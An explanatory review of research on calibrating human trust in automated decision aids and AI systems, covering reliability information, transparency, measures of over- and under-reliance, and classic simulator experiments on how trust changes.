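# Helping users judge how far to trust an AI decision aid: reliability data, transparency, training and simulator practice

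## Trust, trustworthiness and the ways to bring them into line

A decision aid is any automated system, from a fault alarm to a language model, whose output a person may accept, check or reject. Almost no aid is always right, so users have to judge when to rely on it. Engineers and psychologists have studied this judgement since the 1980s, calling it "trust in automation", at first with autopilots and factory controllers and later with machine-learning systems. Much of the research is about how to correct users' judgement when they trust an aid too much or too little, by giving them figures on its reliability, using displays that make its behaviour easier to see, teaching them, or letting them practise with an aid that fails.

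Users can trust an aid too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, cites the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as a case of too much trust. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Pearson (2016) gives a case of too little trust, in which a pilot's automated collision warning was working but conflicted with an air traffic controller's instruction. The pilot followed the controller, and the planes collided.

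### Attitude and behaviour

Trustworthiness is how dependable an aid actually is for a given task under given conditions. Trust is the user's attitude or expectation about that dependability. Reliance is acting on the aid's output or leaving a task to it.

Not everyone separates trust from behaviour. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air-navigation agency EUROCONTROL, defines trust as a willingness to act on a tool's recommendations, which is close to defining it as behaviour. Lee and See define it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to place this attitude in a chain, in which beliefs about the aid shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an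 intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

It is useful to separate trust from use because circumstances often keep people from using automation they trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than the job itself. Another may trust the controller but work by hand out of confidence in their own skill. An air traffic controller may also leave a tool open on the screen and ignore it, so, as Kelly and colleagues point out, even an activated tool is poor evidence of trust. Similarly, the pilot may have distrusted the warning, or he may simply have trusted the human controller more. Pearson notes that very little research had looked at people whose human and automated advisers disagree.

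Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Older papers call these "misuse" and "disuse". Over-reliance can lead to an omission error, in which the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, or a commission error, in which the user acts on the aid's wrong advice.

Complacency, a narrower charge, means checking an automated function less often than its failure rate warrants. Researchers have often inferred it from missed faults, but Kelly and colleagues, following a re-analysis by the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, object to this inference. If an aid rarely fails, the sensible rate of checking is low, and a person who checks at that rate will still miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers have to compare how often the operator checked with how often checking was worthwhile.

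### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In their guidelines for "fostering" trust, Kelly and colleagues say that training should bring controllers' trust in a system to an appropriate level, which means teaching them to distrust a tool that is unreliable. Lee and See's design advice likewise begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Organisations can be tempted to build up trust instead, because they tend to worry that people will not use a new aid.

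Raising users' trust in an aid can increase harm even when it leads to more correct decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and following a wrong one does five times the harm of rejecting a right one. A wary user accepts 60 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. If rejecting a right recommendation counts as one unit of harm, the total is 60 units, 20 from right recommendations rejected and 40 from wrong ones followed. Now suppose a more reassuring interface raises the user's trust so much that they accept everything. This eliminates under-reliance and raises the number of correct decisions from 72 to 80, but the harm rises to 100 units because the user now follows all 20 wrong recommendations.

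If the user instead learns where the aid tends to fail, and accepts 67 of the right recommendations and 1 of the wrong ones, the total is still 68 acceptances, as at the start, but the harm falls to 18. Measuring the level of trust or the rate of acceptance would not have shown this improvement.

Lee and See use three ideas to describe what did improve. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the aid's trustworthiness. On their graph of trust against the aid's capability, good calibration is a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below. Resolution is how much trust changes when trustworthiness changes. For example, an aid might read clear X-rays correctly 95% of the time and blurred ones 60% of the time, while a radiologist expects about 80% accuracy on both. If the two kinds of image are equally common, her trust is close to right on average, but it doesn't help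 her judge the aid's reading of a particular image.

Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function of the aid or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver might trust a car's lane-keeping but not its braking. With high temporal specificity, trust follows the aid's capability from moment to moment rather than only its long-run record. Lee and See observe that resolution and specificity are especially important when an aid's performance depends heavily on context. These properties are harder to measure than to represent on a diagram.

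### Muir's remedies

In 1987, Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in Moray's group at the University of Toronto, set out the problem of calibrating trust in *Trust between humans and machines, and the design of decision aids*. She based her model on trust between people. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had recently described trust in close relationships as having three components. Predictability is how well one can foresee the partner's specific behaviour. Dependability concerns the qualities one attributes to the partner as a person. Faith is a conviction about the future that goes beyond the evidence so far. In Muir's model, a user first learns whether an aid behaves regularly, then comes to regard it as dependable, and finally trusts it in situations new to both.

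Her first remedy for poor calibration was to help users perceive the aid's trustworthiness through data on its predictability, greater observability (how much of the aid's state, actions and limits a user can see), training in how it works, and simulated exposure to risky events. The simulation follows from the model, in which a partner shows dependability when something is at stake. Ordinary work with a fairly good aid offers few such occasions, so users need a simulator to experience them.

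Muir's other three remedies do not target the user's perception of the aid. The first changes the user's criterion, the standard an aid must meet before the user counts it as trustworthy. A user may know that an aid is right nine times in ten and still reject it because she expects a machine to be right every time. She needs a clear account of the limits of the aid's competence so that her expectations become realistic; more observability will not help her. The second remedy is to divide the work so that the person has the greater authority over decisions. The third is to find the particular source of a user's poor calibration and treat that.

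The first two remedies are hard to separate in practice, because the same reliability figure can serve both. When users learn that an aid is 90% reliable, one who had guessed 70% corrects that estimate, and one who had demanded perfection lowers that standard. Both may then use the aid more, so researchers who record only usage cannot tell which change occurred. If the figure had no effect, the two users would need different help.

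The analogy with couples is limited because a machine has no intentions and does not care whether its user trusts it. Lee and See address the lack of intentions by attributing them to the designers, whose purposes the machine embodies. When Muir and Moray tested the order of the stages in 1996, their results suggested the reverse, with faith coming first. *Revisiting Trust in Machines* later re-examined this question using a reprogrammed version of their simulated pasteurising plant. Lee and See offer a sensible explanation for faith coming first: people often read about an aid's purpose before they see it do anything. On their account, trust has no fixed sequence and grows from whatever information is available.

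### Performance, process and purpose

The important variable is therefore the kind of information, and Lee and See distinguish three kinds. Performance information describes what the aid does: its past and present reliability, predictability and ability. Process information describes how the aid works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose information describes why the designers built it and for what range of uses.

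The simplest way to convey performance is a reliability figure. Lee and See advise designers to show both past performance and how it depended on the situation. The second matters more for resolution, because a single overall figure gives the radiologist no reason to treat the blurred X-ray differently. A confidence score, the aid's own estimate of how likely a single output is to be correct, describes performance at the present moment, so it bears on temporal specificity if the estimate is accurate. Practice with simulated failures also conveys performance, by letting users watch the aid go wrong.

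Users can learn about the aid's process, or how it works, from displays of intermediate results, explanations, summaries of its behaviour and lessons on its mechanism. These should improve the user's mental model, the set of beliefs about how the aid works and when it fails. A user who understands the mechanism can work out what the aid will probably do in cases its track record doesn't cover. Complex algorithms make this difficult. Lee and See suggest that a simpler and less capable aid may sometimes be the better choice, if users can follow it and so know when to rely on it.

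Documentation and onboarding, the instruction and practice a person gets before starting to use an aid, are the main places to explain the aid's purpose. A collision alarm's purpose can be stated in one sentence. But a language model will attempt an answer to nearly any question, so describing its purpose does little to identify the tasks it handles badly. Its users have to rely more on information about performance and process.

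Users also infer one kind of information from another, guessing how the aid works from its results, or what results to expect from the designers' stated intent. They trust the aid less when these kinds of information conflict. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with several bases is more stable than trust with one. This stability can help or harm calibration, because trust that survives one unlucky failure may also survive a failure that should have changed it.

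Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a closed loop. Trust leads people to rely on an aid, and relying on it lets them see how it performs, which alters their trust. With some aids, the loop breaks as soon as the user stops relying on them. An operator running a pump manually cannot see how well its automatic controller would have done, whereas someone who ignores a system that highlights possible targets on a screen can still notice whether it picks the right ones. Two operators who start with slightly different attitudes to the pump controller may therefore differ widely in their trust over time, because one uses it and comes to trust it while the other never sees how it performs. This is the best argument for supplying information from outside the loop, through reliability figures, training or a simulator.

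### Judging by the surface

Lee and See call their design advice tentative and warn that making information available will not by itself produce appropriate trust. People take in information in three ways. They can reason it through, judge by category, rule or reputation (as when someone trusts an engineer because of the training engineers receive), or respond by feeling. In Lee and See's model, feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

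Users need time and information to reason about whether to trust a system. Most cannot inspect an algorithm, and many never learn whether a given output was correct, so they fall back on what they can perceive, including features with no obvious link to how dependable the system is. Lee and See report a 2001 survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on a "real world feel" that came from features such as fast responses, a street address and photographs of the organisation. In another study of the time, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Appearance also affects behaviour. In a 1999 study, pilots became more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when the aid included detailed pictures.

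Surface cues can be good evidence. A worker in a plant that had switched to computer control described how he used to judge the boiler by its sound and the colour of the fire, and how uneasy he felt away from them. Those cues came from the process itself, and years of work had taught him what they meant. A photograph or a fluent sentence has no such connection with the thing it makes seem trustworthy.

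*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) applies this thinking to AI. It treats the design of an AI system as communication, in which developers choose the "trustworthiness cues" that users will see, and argues that developers should choose them deliberately. The range of possible cues keeps growing, partly because the demand for transparency calls for information about a model's capabilities, limitations, decision processes and origins. Explanations are among these cues, and the paper notes that one goal of the many techniques for generating them is to build users' trust. An explanation that builds trust when the model is wrong makes calibration worse.

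## How to measure whether trust matches reliability

To tell whether an explanation or a reliability figure has improved calibration, researchers have to measure both users' trust and the aid's reliability. They can ask users how dependable they think the aid is and compare the answers with its record, or watch what users do when the aid is right and when it is wrong. The two methods often give different results, so an intervention can improve calibration on one measure but not the other.

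To illustrate the measures, imagine an aid that labels each ship in a harbour camera's pictures as a ferry or a freighter. It is right in 90% of clear pictures and 60% of foggy ones. Two thirds of the pictures are clear, so it is right 80% of the time overall.

### Comparing beliefs with the aid's record

The simplest measure takes the user's estimate of how often the aid is right and subtracts how often it actually is:

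> calibration error = estimated reliability − actual reliability

A positive result means the user trusts the aid too much, and a negative one means too little. A user who expects 80% in all weather scores zero, so she is calibrated on average, but she underestimates the aid by 10 points in clear weather and overestimates it by 20 in fog. These errors cancel only because clear pictures are twice as common as foggy ones. If researchers instead average the sizes of her errors, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, the result is about 13 points.

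To measure resolution, researchers need the aid to perform differently in at least two conditions:

> resolution = change in estimated reliability ÷ change in actual reliability

Our user's estimate doesn't change when the aid's reliability drops by 30 points, so her resolution is zero. Someone who correctly expects 90% in clear weather and 60% in fog has a resolution of 1. Someone who expects 70% and 40% also scores 1, because he knows how much fog matters, even though he underrates the aid by 20 points in both conditions. Resolution doesn't measure that constant error, so researchers need both numbers.

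A score well above 1 is also bad. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, used a similar measure, trust sensitivity, which tracks how much a person's trust changes as the aid's reliability changes. They warned that people whose trust changes dramatically may be overreacting, and may rely on the aid badly as a result.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

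Behavioural measures look at the user's decisions. The two basic ones are rates:

> over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
>
> under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose the user working alone labels 75% of ships correctly in any weather. If she always follows the aid, she will be right 80% of the time. If she follows it only in clear pictures and uses her own judgement in fog, she will be right 85% of the time (two thirds of 90% plus one third of 75%). Being well calibrated on average is not enough to reach 85%. If she expects the aid to be right 80% of the time in all weather, and knows that she is right 75% of the time on her own, she will sensibly always follow it and miss the extra five points.

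Researchers usually can't see whether a person followed the advice, only whether the final answer matches it, so these rates can count chance agreement as reliance. For example, an aid might mislabel 60 of 300 pictures, while a user who never looks at its labels gets 25% of the pictures wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's, she will also be wrong on about 15 of those 60. With only two labels to choose from, her wrong answers will match the aid's, so her over-reliance rate will be about 25%.

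### Comparing answers before and after advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this problem by recording the user's own answer first. The user answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Appropriate reliance then means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference, and two ratios describe it:

> relative AI reliance (RAIR) = times the user switched to right advice ÷ times the user was wrong at first and the advice was right
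>
> relative self-reliance (RSR) = times the user kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the user was right at first and the advice was wrong

Both ratios leave out the cases where the user's first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. In the harbour example, that removes 195 of the 300 pictures and leaves 105. Only the aid is right on 60 of these, and only the user is right on the other 45. The table compares four users who all give the same first answers.

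| User | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | RAIR | RSR | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 25% | 25% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Follows it only in clear pictures | 50% | 6% | 75% | 67% | 85% |
| Gives way in 60 of the 105 disagreements, at random | 68% | 11% | 57% | 43% | 78% |

Adding the two ratios gives a quick check on whether a user can tell good advice from bad. A user who defers to the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of who is right, will score 100% in total, because any gain in RAIR is offset by an equal loss in RSR. Only the user who pays attention to the weather scores higher, at 142%.

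Reporting only one of these ratios can mislead, because one can improve while the other gets worse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that showed users similar examples with explanations that listed the features behind the aid's answer. RAIR was 0.3% to 32.9% higher with examples. But RSR was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. People who saw examples corrected more of their own mistakes but also gave up more of their own right answers.

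The ratios also have weaknesses. One is that they use few cases. In the harbour example, only 15% of pictures count towards RSR, so a participant who sees 20 pictures contributes about three and can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Another is that asking for an answer first changes the task. People who have already worked through a picture may be better able to reject bad advice than people who see the aid's label straight away, as many real users do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance and found that 20 asked for an answer before giving advice, so the results may not carry over to aids that show their advice straight away.

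### Why a fall in reliance proves little

Suppose the user who always follows the aid takes a course on its limitations, and afterwards her answers match the aid's in 85% of cases instead of 100%. The last two rows of the table show two ways this could happen. If she has learned to distrust the aid in fog, her accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. If she has become warier in general and rejects its advice at random, her accuracy falls to 78%. Over-reliance drops from 100% to 50% in the first case and to 68% in the second, so even a fall in over-reliance doesn't show that she has learned anything about when the aid fails.

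Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that a person should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. Researchers therefore need to report both over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and many don't. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance but not under-reliance.

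A rise in the share of appropriate responses can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with advice drawn from several kinds of data, in which explanations raised that share by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). According to the paper, the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When an aid is usually right, a reassuring interface that leads users to accept all its advice also raises the share of appropriate responses.

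### Why questionnaires, ratings and behaviour disagree

The most common trust questionnaires don't have people rate reliability in units that anyone could check. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) built one from words related to trust and distrust. They began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires. Seven graduate students of linguistics and English judged which of these had to do with trust. After additions and deletions, 96 words remained, including "loyalty" and "deception" as well as "reliability". Another 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust, and the team grouped the words into 12 clusters and based the questionnaire on them.

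That is a careful way to find out what people mean by trust, but a score of 5 out of 7 on such a scale does not correspond to any particular success rate. If the harbour user scores the aid at 5 in clear weather and 4 in fog, her trust has moved in the right direction, but we can't tell whether it has moved far enough. In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by measuring trust, reliance and the system's capability on ratio scales, which have a true zero and allow direct comparison. They used a game in which people cooperate with a robot.

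When users rate their trust also affects the rating. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a review of 96 papers, reports one study in which ratings taken throughout a session reflected trust better than a rating at the end. It also cites evidence that the events just before a rating affect it most. A questionnaire given after a run of foggy pictures may therefore produce a lower score than the same questionnaire given after a run of clear ones, even though the aid's overall record is the same.

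Ratings after each case avoid some of this and can capture resolution, because researchers can sort them by condition. But they also reflect the user's own view of the case. If she can clearly see a ferry and the aid says "ferry", she will rate its answer as almost certainly correct whatever she thinks of the aid. If she rates right answers high and wrong ones low, that may show only that she is good at recognising ships.

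People may use an aid they distrust, just as an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Mary, who doesn't believe her satnav is accurate but uses it anyway because she doesn't know the way. If the satnav is accurate, her use of it matches its reliability, but her trust is too low.

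You can't always tell what a user believes from her behaviour, even if she is fully rational. Suppose she knows that the aid is right in 60% of foggy pictures, but she is right in only 55% of them. She should follow it in fog too, so she will follow it everywhere, just as a user who thinks it is 80% reliable in all weathers would. Their trust differs completely in resolution, but a record of their choices would not show this. The difference would matter only later, for instance if she became good enough at reading foggy pictures to start overruling the aid there.

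### What two reviews found

Wischnewski and colleagues included only experiments that related users' trust to what the aid could do. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing the aid's ability. Only two medical papers met this criterion. In many other medical papers, researchers had tried to raise trust regardless of how well the system worked.

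The most common method in the 96 remaining papers was to give people aids of high and low reliability and check whether they rated the more reliable one as more trustworthy. The reviewers object that this shows only that users can rank the aids, which they could do correctly while overtrusting or undertrusting both. Other papers correlated trust with reliability, which comes closer to measuring resolution but has the weakness that Merritt and colleagues pointed out.

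The reviewers counted 18 papers that measured how far users' reliance departed from the ideal. In one, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image by hand or leave it to an aid, earning credit for speed and accuracy. The researchers could work out from the aid's reliability how many images a person ought to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as too much trust and 10 as too little. This measure clearly defines over- and under-reliance, though a participant who delegated 18 may just have wanted less work. The measure also depends on scoring rules chosen by the experimenters, and real jobs rarely have such rules.

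Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and June 2022. Nearly 40% relied on what people said about their trust, about 26% on behaviour alone, and nearly 20% on both. The remaining 14% were theoretical and had no user study. Wischnewski and colleagues, by contrast, report that studies most often combined self-report and behaviour. The two reviews probably differ because they included different papers.

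Definitions varied as much as methods. One paper in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues defined appropriate trust as a match between beliefs and trustworthiness, another as the gap between actual and ideal delegation, and a third, in effect, as the accuracy of people's final decisions. The same user can therefore do well, badly or somewhere in between, depending on the definition. In the harbour example, the user who expects 80% accuracy everywhere and always follows the aid has no calibration error on average, scores 100% for over-reliance and reaches 80% accuracy.

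About a third of the user studies in that review measured trust only once, so they could not track how trust changed with the aid's reliability. The participants and settings also limit the results. Two thirds of the user studies recruited non-experts, and only one used a risky task, dismantling vehicle batteries for recycling. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies.

### Do trust and appropriate reliance share a measure?

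Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the two concepts are different. Researchers typically vary how good the aid is, count how often people follow it, and present the result as evidence about trust in some papers and about reliance in others. If Benk and Sokol are right, much of the literature on calibrating trust has not measured trust.

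The criticism that studies treat behaviour as trust is right for part of the literature. The 26% of papers that used only behaviour did treat agreement with the aid as trust, and some scored appropriate trust by adding up agreement with right advice and disagreement with wrong advice. That is the same calculation as the rates of over- and under-reliance, which Raees and Papangelis trace back to research on trust. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) continues the practice, describing trust in this kind of experiment as something researchers capture through both people's decisions and their self-reports. But the criticism doesn't apply to the 40% of papers that used only self-report. They usually have the opposite problem of measuring an attitude and leaving open what people would do.

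Treating trust and reliance as the same thing can mislead, because evidence suggests that a measure of one can't stand in for the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how far participants said they relied on the system and how often they followed its recommendations was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

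Some of the gap must be noise, since an unreliable questionnaire would lower the correlation even if it measured the same thing as the behaviour. But if both measures had a reliability of 0.7, which is plausible for a short scale, correcting for noise would raise the correlation only to about 0.6. The self-report in this experiment was also about reliance, so it should have been closer to behaviour than a general question about trust would be. The result concerns how often people followed the aid, whether or not it was right, so it can't show how well either measure tracks appropriate reliance.

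The objection therefore applies to studies that use agreement as a measure of trust, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between trust and agreement. Researchers can measure both by asking users for a percentage in each condition and recording their decisions separately. They could then distinguish a user who doesn't know that fog matters from one who knows but follows the aid anyway.

Benk and Sokol also object that a decision aid can give a correct answer to the wrong question, a broader problem that better questionnaires would not solve. In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail with a storm coming. A decision aid recommends the left path as the shorter one, and it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures his head. By every measure above, he relied on the aid appropriately, because its answer was correct. But the question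 should not have been which path was shorter, since waiting or turning back might have been wiser than taking either.

They argue that calibration makes sense in what decision theorists call a small world, where the options and possible outcomes are known and someone can say which answer was right. They consider the objection that researchers only need a more rigorous theory, such as one that specifies how much each outcome is worth and what an ideal user would do. They answer that such a theory works only after someone has defined the problem.

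These measures are still useful, but every formula here requires a known correct answer, such as whether a ship is a ferry or a freighter. There is no such answer to whether someone should change careers, so researchers can't compute an over-reliance rate for a language model that gives this advice. They could still compute one for the checkable claims in the advice, such as a salary figure or an entry requirement.

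## What users learn from ordinary use

People who get no reliability figures, explanations or training still learn about an aid by watching it succeed and fail. Any method for correcting their trust has to do better than ordinary use alone. Ordinary use can teach people quickly when failures are common and they soon find out whether the aid was right. It works much less well when failures are rare, when outcomes stay hidden, when people stop using the aid, or when the aid changes.

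### A simple model of changing trust

In the simplest model, each use closes a fixed share of the gap between the user's trust and the performance she has just observed:

> new trust = old trust + share × (observed performance − old trust)

Suppose an aid's reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a user's trust starts at 0.9, and each use closes 10% of the gap between her trust and the aid's reliability. Her trust falls to 0.87 after one use and to about 0.84 after two. Even after ten uses, 35% of the gap remains, so her trust is about 0.7, which is still about 0.1 too high.

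The share determines the temporal specificity of the user's trust, or how quickly trust follows changes in the aid's reliability. A larger share makes trust adjust faster, but it also makes trust react more to luck, because the user sees single successes (1) and failures (0) rather than the aid's average reliability. If an aid's reliability stays at 80%, trust will typically be about 9 points too high or too low with a share of 0.1, and about 23 points off with a share of 0.5. The best share is therefore larger for an aid whose reliability changes often than for a stable one.

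### Faults in a simulated dairy

The evidence for this kind of model comes from experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray ran with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the first, published in 1992. Participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or automatically. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after the faults.

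Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that a fault reduced trust over several trials rather than all at once. Lee and See describe this as inertia. The largest change comes immediately and smaller ones follow, as a first-order equation predicts. Trust gradually recovered after a temporary fault. When a fault lasted, trust declined until operators understood the problem and learned to work around it.

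Trust explained much of operators' behavior only when combined with their confidence in their own manual control. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Because the model included individual bias, these figures overstate how much trust and self-confidence explained on their own.

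Muir and Moray used a similar plant in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). They found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A visible but harmless glitch can therefore reduce trust in an aid more than a serious fault that nobody notices, which is a problem for calibration. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems.

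The kind of fault also seemed to matter. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error. A later reconstruction of the plant shows why this might be reasonable. In one condition, the pump always ran 10% faster than the operator had asked. An operator who wanted a flow of 100 and got 110 could ask for 91 next time and get almost 100. In another condition, the pump's error varied at random, usually by only a few percent, and no adjustment could remove it. Operators can learn to rely on a machine with a known fault. The simple model leaves this out because it represents everything operators know about the machine as one number.

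This result may not hold. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the plant and tested 12 students, more than in the original study, before extending the work to a driving simulator and a second group of pasteuriser operators. She concluded that whether a failure occurred, and what type it was, could have relatively little effect on trust in process control. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also failed to reproduce the original order of the stages of trust. Dependability, rather than faith, best predicted trust throughout. Unlike the operators in the original study, theirs used automatic control more than manual control, so growing familiarity with automation since the 1980s may explain some of the differences.

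### How close trust comes to the aid's accuracy

Faults were rare in the dairy, but Yang and her co-authors studied an aid that failed often. They showed 75 people 150 pictures for two seconds each, distracted them with another memory task, and then asked them which picture in each of 40 pairs they had seen before. For each pair, participants chose, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again and learned whether their final answer was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a slider, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it failed.

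Right advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. *How users adjust trust in automation* (Yang, Wickens and Hölttä-Otto, 2016) had already reported that wrong advice changes trust more than right advice does. Researchers often take this as evidence that trust is hard to build and easy to lose.

But the simple model produces the same pattern without any bias against failure. If trust is at 75 and the share is 0.05, a success adds 1.25 points, a twentieth of the 25-point gap to 100. A failure subtracts 3.75 points, a twentieth of the 75-point gap to zero. Yang found almost exactly these changes among people who had answered correctly themselves and kept their answer. When an aid is usually right, each failure has to lower trust by more than each success raises it, or trust would climb to the top of the scale and stay there.

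Users may still trust an aid somewhat less than its reliability warrants. By the last trial, trust averaged 57 in the group whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. These averages are 6 to 13 points below the aids' reliability, which could mean that users gave extra weight to failures. The gap could also come from the slider used to measure trust, since its points, like questionnaire scores, need not correspond to success rates.

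Other differences are harder to explain as simple averaging. Trust fell by 5.0 points when participants switched from a right answer to the aid's wrong one, but by only 3.7 when they kept their right answer. It rose by 1.9 points when right advice corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 when the participant already had the answer. The advice was equally good or bad in each pair of cases, so people were judging the aid partly by how it affected their own answers. Two users who see the same record may therefore trust the aid to different degrees because one is better at the task.

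Users learned quickly in an experiment reported in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2019). Thirty people played quality inspectors in a factory making drinking glasses. They could not see each glass, but a warning light showed whether an automatic monitor had classified it as faulty, and they chose to pass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition and estimated the monitor's accuracy so far. Each person worked with seven monitors, ranging from 30% to 90% accurate, with 30 trials per monitor.

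After one trial, participants' trust did not differ between the monitors. After five trials, average trust followed the monitors' true order of accuracy, and by about trial 25 it had stopped changing. Final estimates were close for the monitors that were right 70% to 90% of the time, but off by more than 10 points for the least accurate ones.

These were easy conditions for learning. Every outcome was visible, and the researchers spread the errors evenly, so an 80% monitor made exactly two mistakes in every ten trials. If errors fall at random, an aid that is right 80% of the time has only a 30% chance of getting exactly eight trials right out of ten, and a user could easily see it get six or ten right. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) describes an experiment by Yang and Hölttä-Otto in which people undertrusted very reliable aids and overtrusted very unreliable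 ones, though their calibration improved with experience. The simple model predicts this if people start with moderate trust and adjust it gradually.

Knowing an aid's accuracy did not always lead people to use it well. Yu's participants had no information except the monitor's light, so they should have followed it if they thought it was right more than half the time and done the opposite if they thought it was right less often than that. In the last five trials, people who estimated its accuracy at 51% to 60% followed the light 75% of the time. Those who estimated it at 10% or less still followed the light 45% of the time, although by their own estimate doing the opposite would have been right at least 90% of the time.

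### When failures are rare

Suppose an aid fails at random, on average once in 500 uses. About two thirds of users will see no failures in their first 200 uses ((499/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 67%), and a user who sees one will observe a failure rate two and a half times the true rate. It takes about 1,500 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

A user who sees one failure also learns little about when to expect the next. Suppose all the failures occur in a condition that comes up once in 100 uses, and the aid is wrong in a fifth of those cases. The overall failure rate is still one in 500. In 200 uses, the user will meet the condition only about twice, so she gets very little practice where she most needs it. If she meets it exactly twice, there is a 64% chance that the aid will be right both times.

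Someone who uses a language model for many kinds of question has a similar problem even if failures are common. If she asks 200 questions spread evenly over 20 subjects, she sees ten answers in each. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time in one subject and 70% in another. Even if she learns whether every answer was correct, the weaker subject has about a one in five chance of looking at least as good as the stronger one. She could therefore estimate the model's overall accuracy well and still have poor resolution across subjects.

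Growing trust makes the problem worse. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. If a user checks only half the outputs of the aid that fails once in 500 uses, her chance of noticing no failure in 200 uses rises from 67% to 82%.

Competing work has a similar effect. Lee and See review experiments in which people monitored reliable automation while doing other tasks and missed many of its failures. People whose only job was to monitor caught almost all of them. Experienced pilots had the same difficulty, so lack of skill does not fully explain the problem. In another experiment, participants were substantially better at detecting failures after doing the monitored task by hand for ten minutes.

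### When outcomes stay hidden

In the experiments by Yang and by Yu, participants learned after each trial whether their answer was right. In many jobs, people find out only about some cases, and the aid's advice determines which ones. For example, an aid might screen 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a disease. It flags 40 of the sick patients and 60 healthy ones, and the doctor orders further tests for these 100. She sends home the other 900, 10 of whom are ill. The aid has been right about 930 patients, or 93%, but in the cases she follows up she sees 60 false alarms and only 40 correct warnings. She will probably learn to distrust the alarms, and she won't find out about the 10 missed patients unless they come back.

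A user who never sees the outcome may judge the aid by whether it agrees with her. In the ferry and freighter example, the aid is right in 90% of clear pictures and 60% of foggy ones, and the user is right in 75% of both. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 70% of clear pictures and 55% of foggy ones. If she treats agreement as accuracy, she will underestimate the aid in both conditions, and her estimate will fall by only 15 points when its reliability falls by 30, which gives her a resolution of 0.5.

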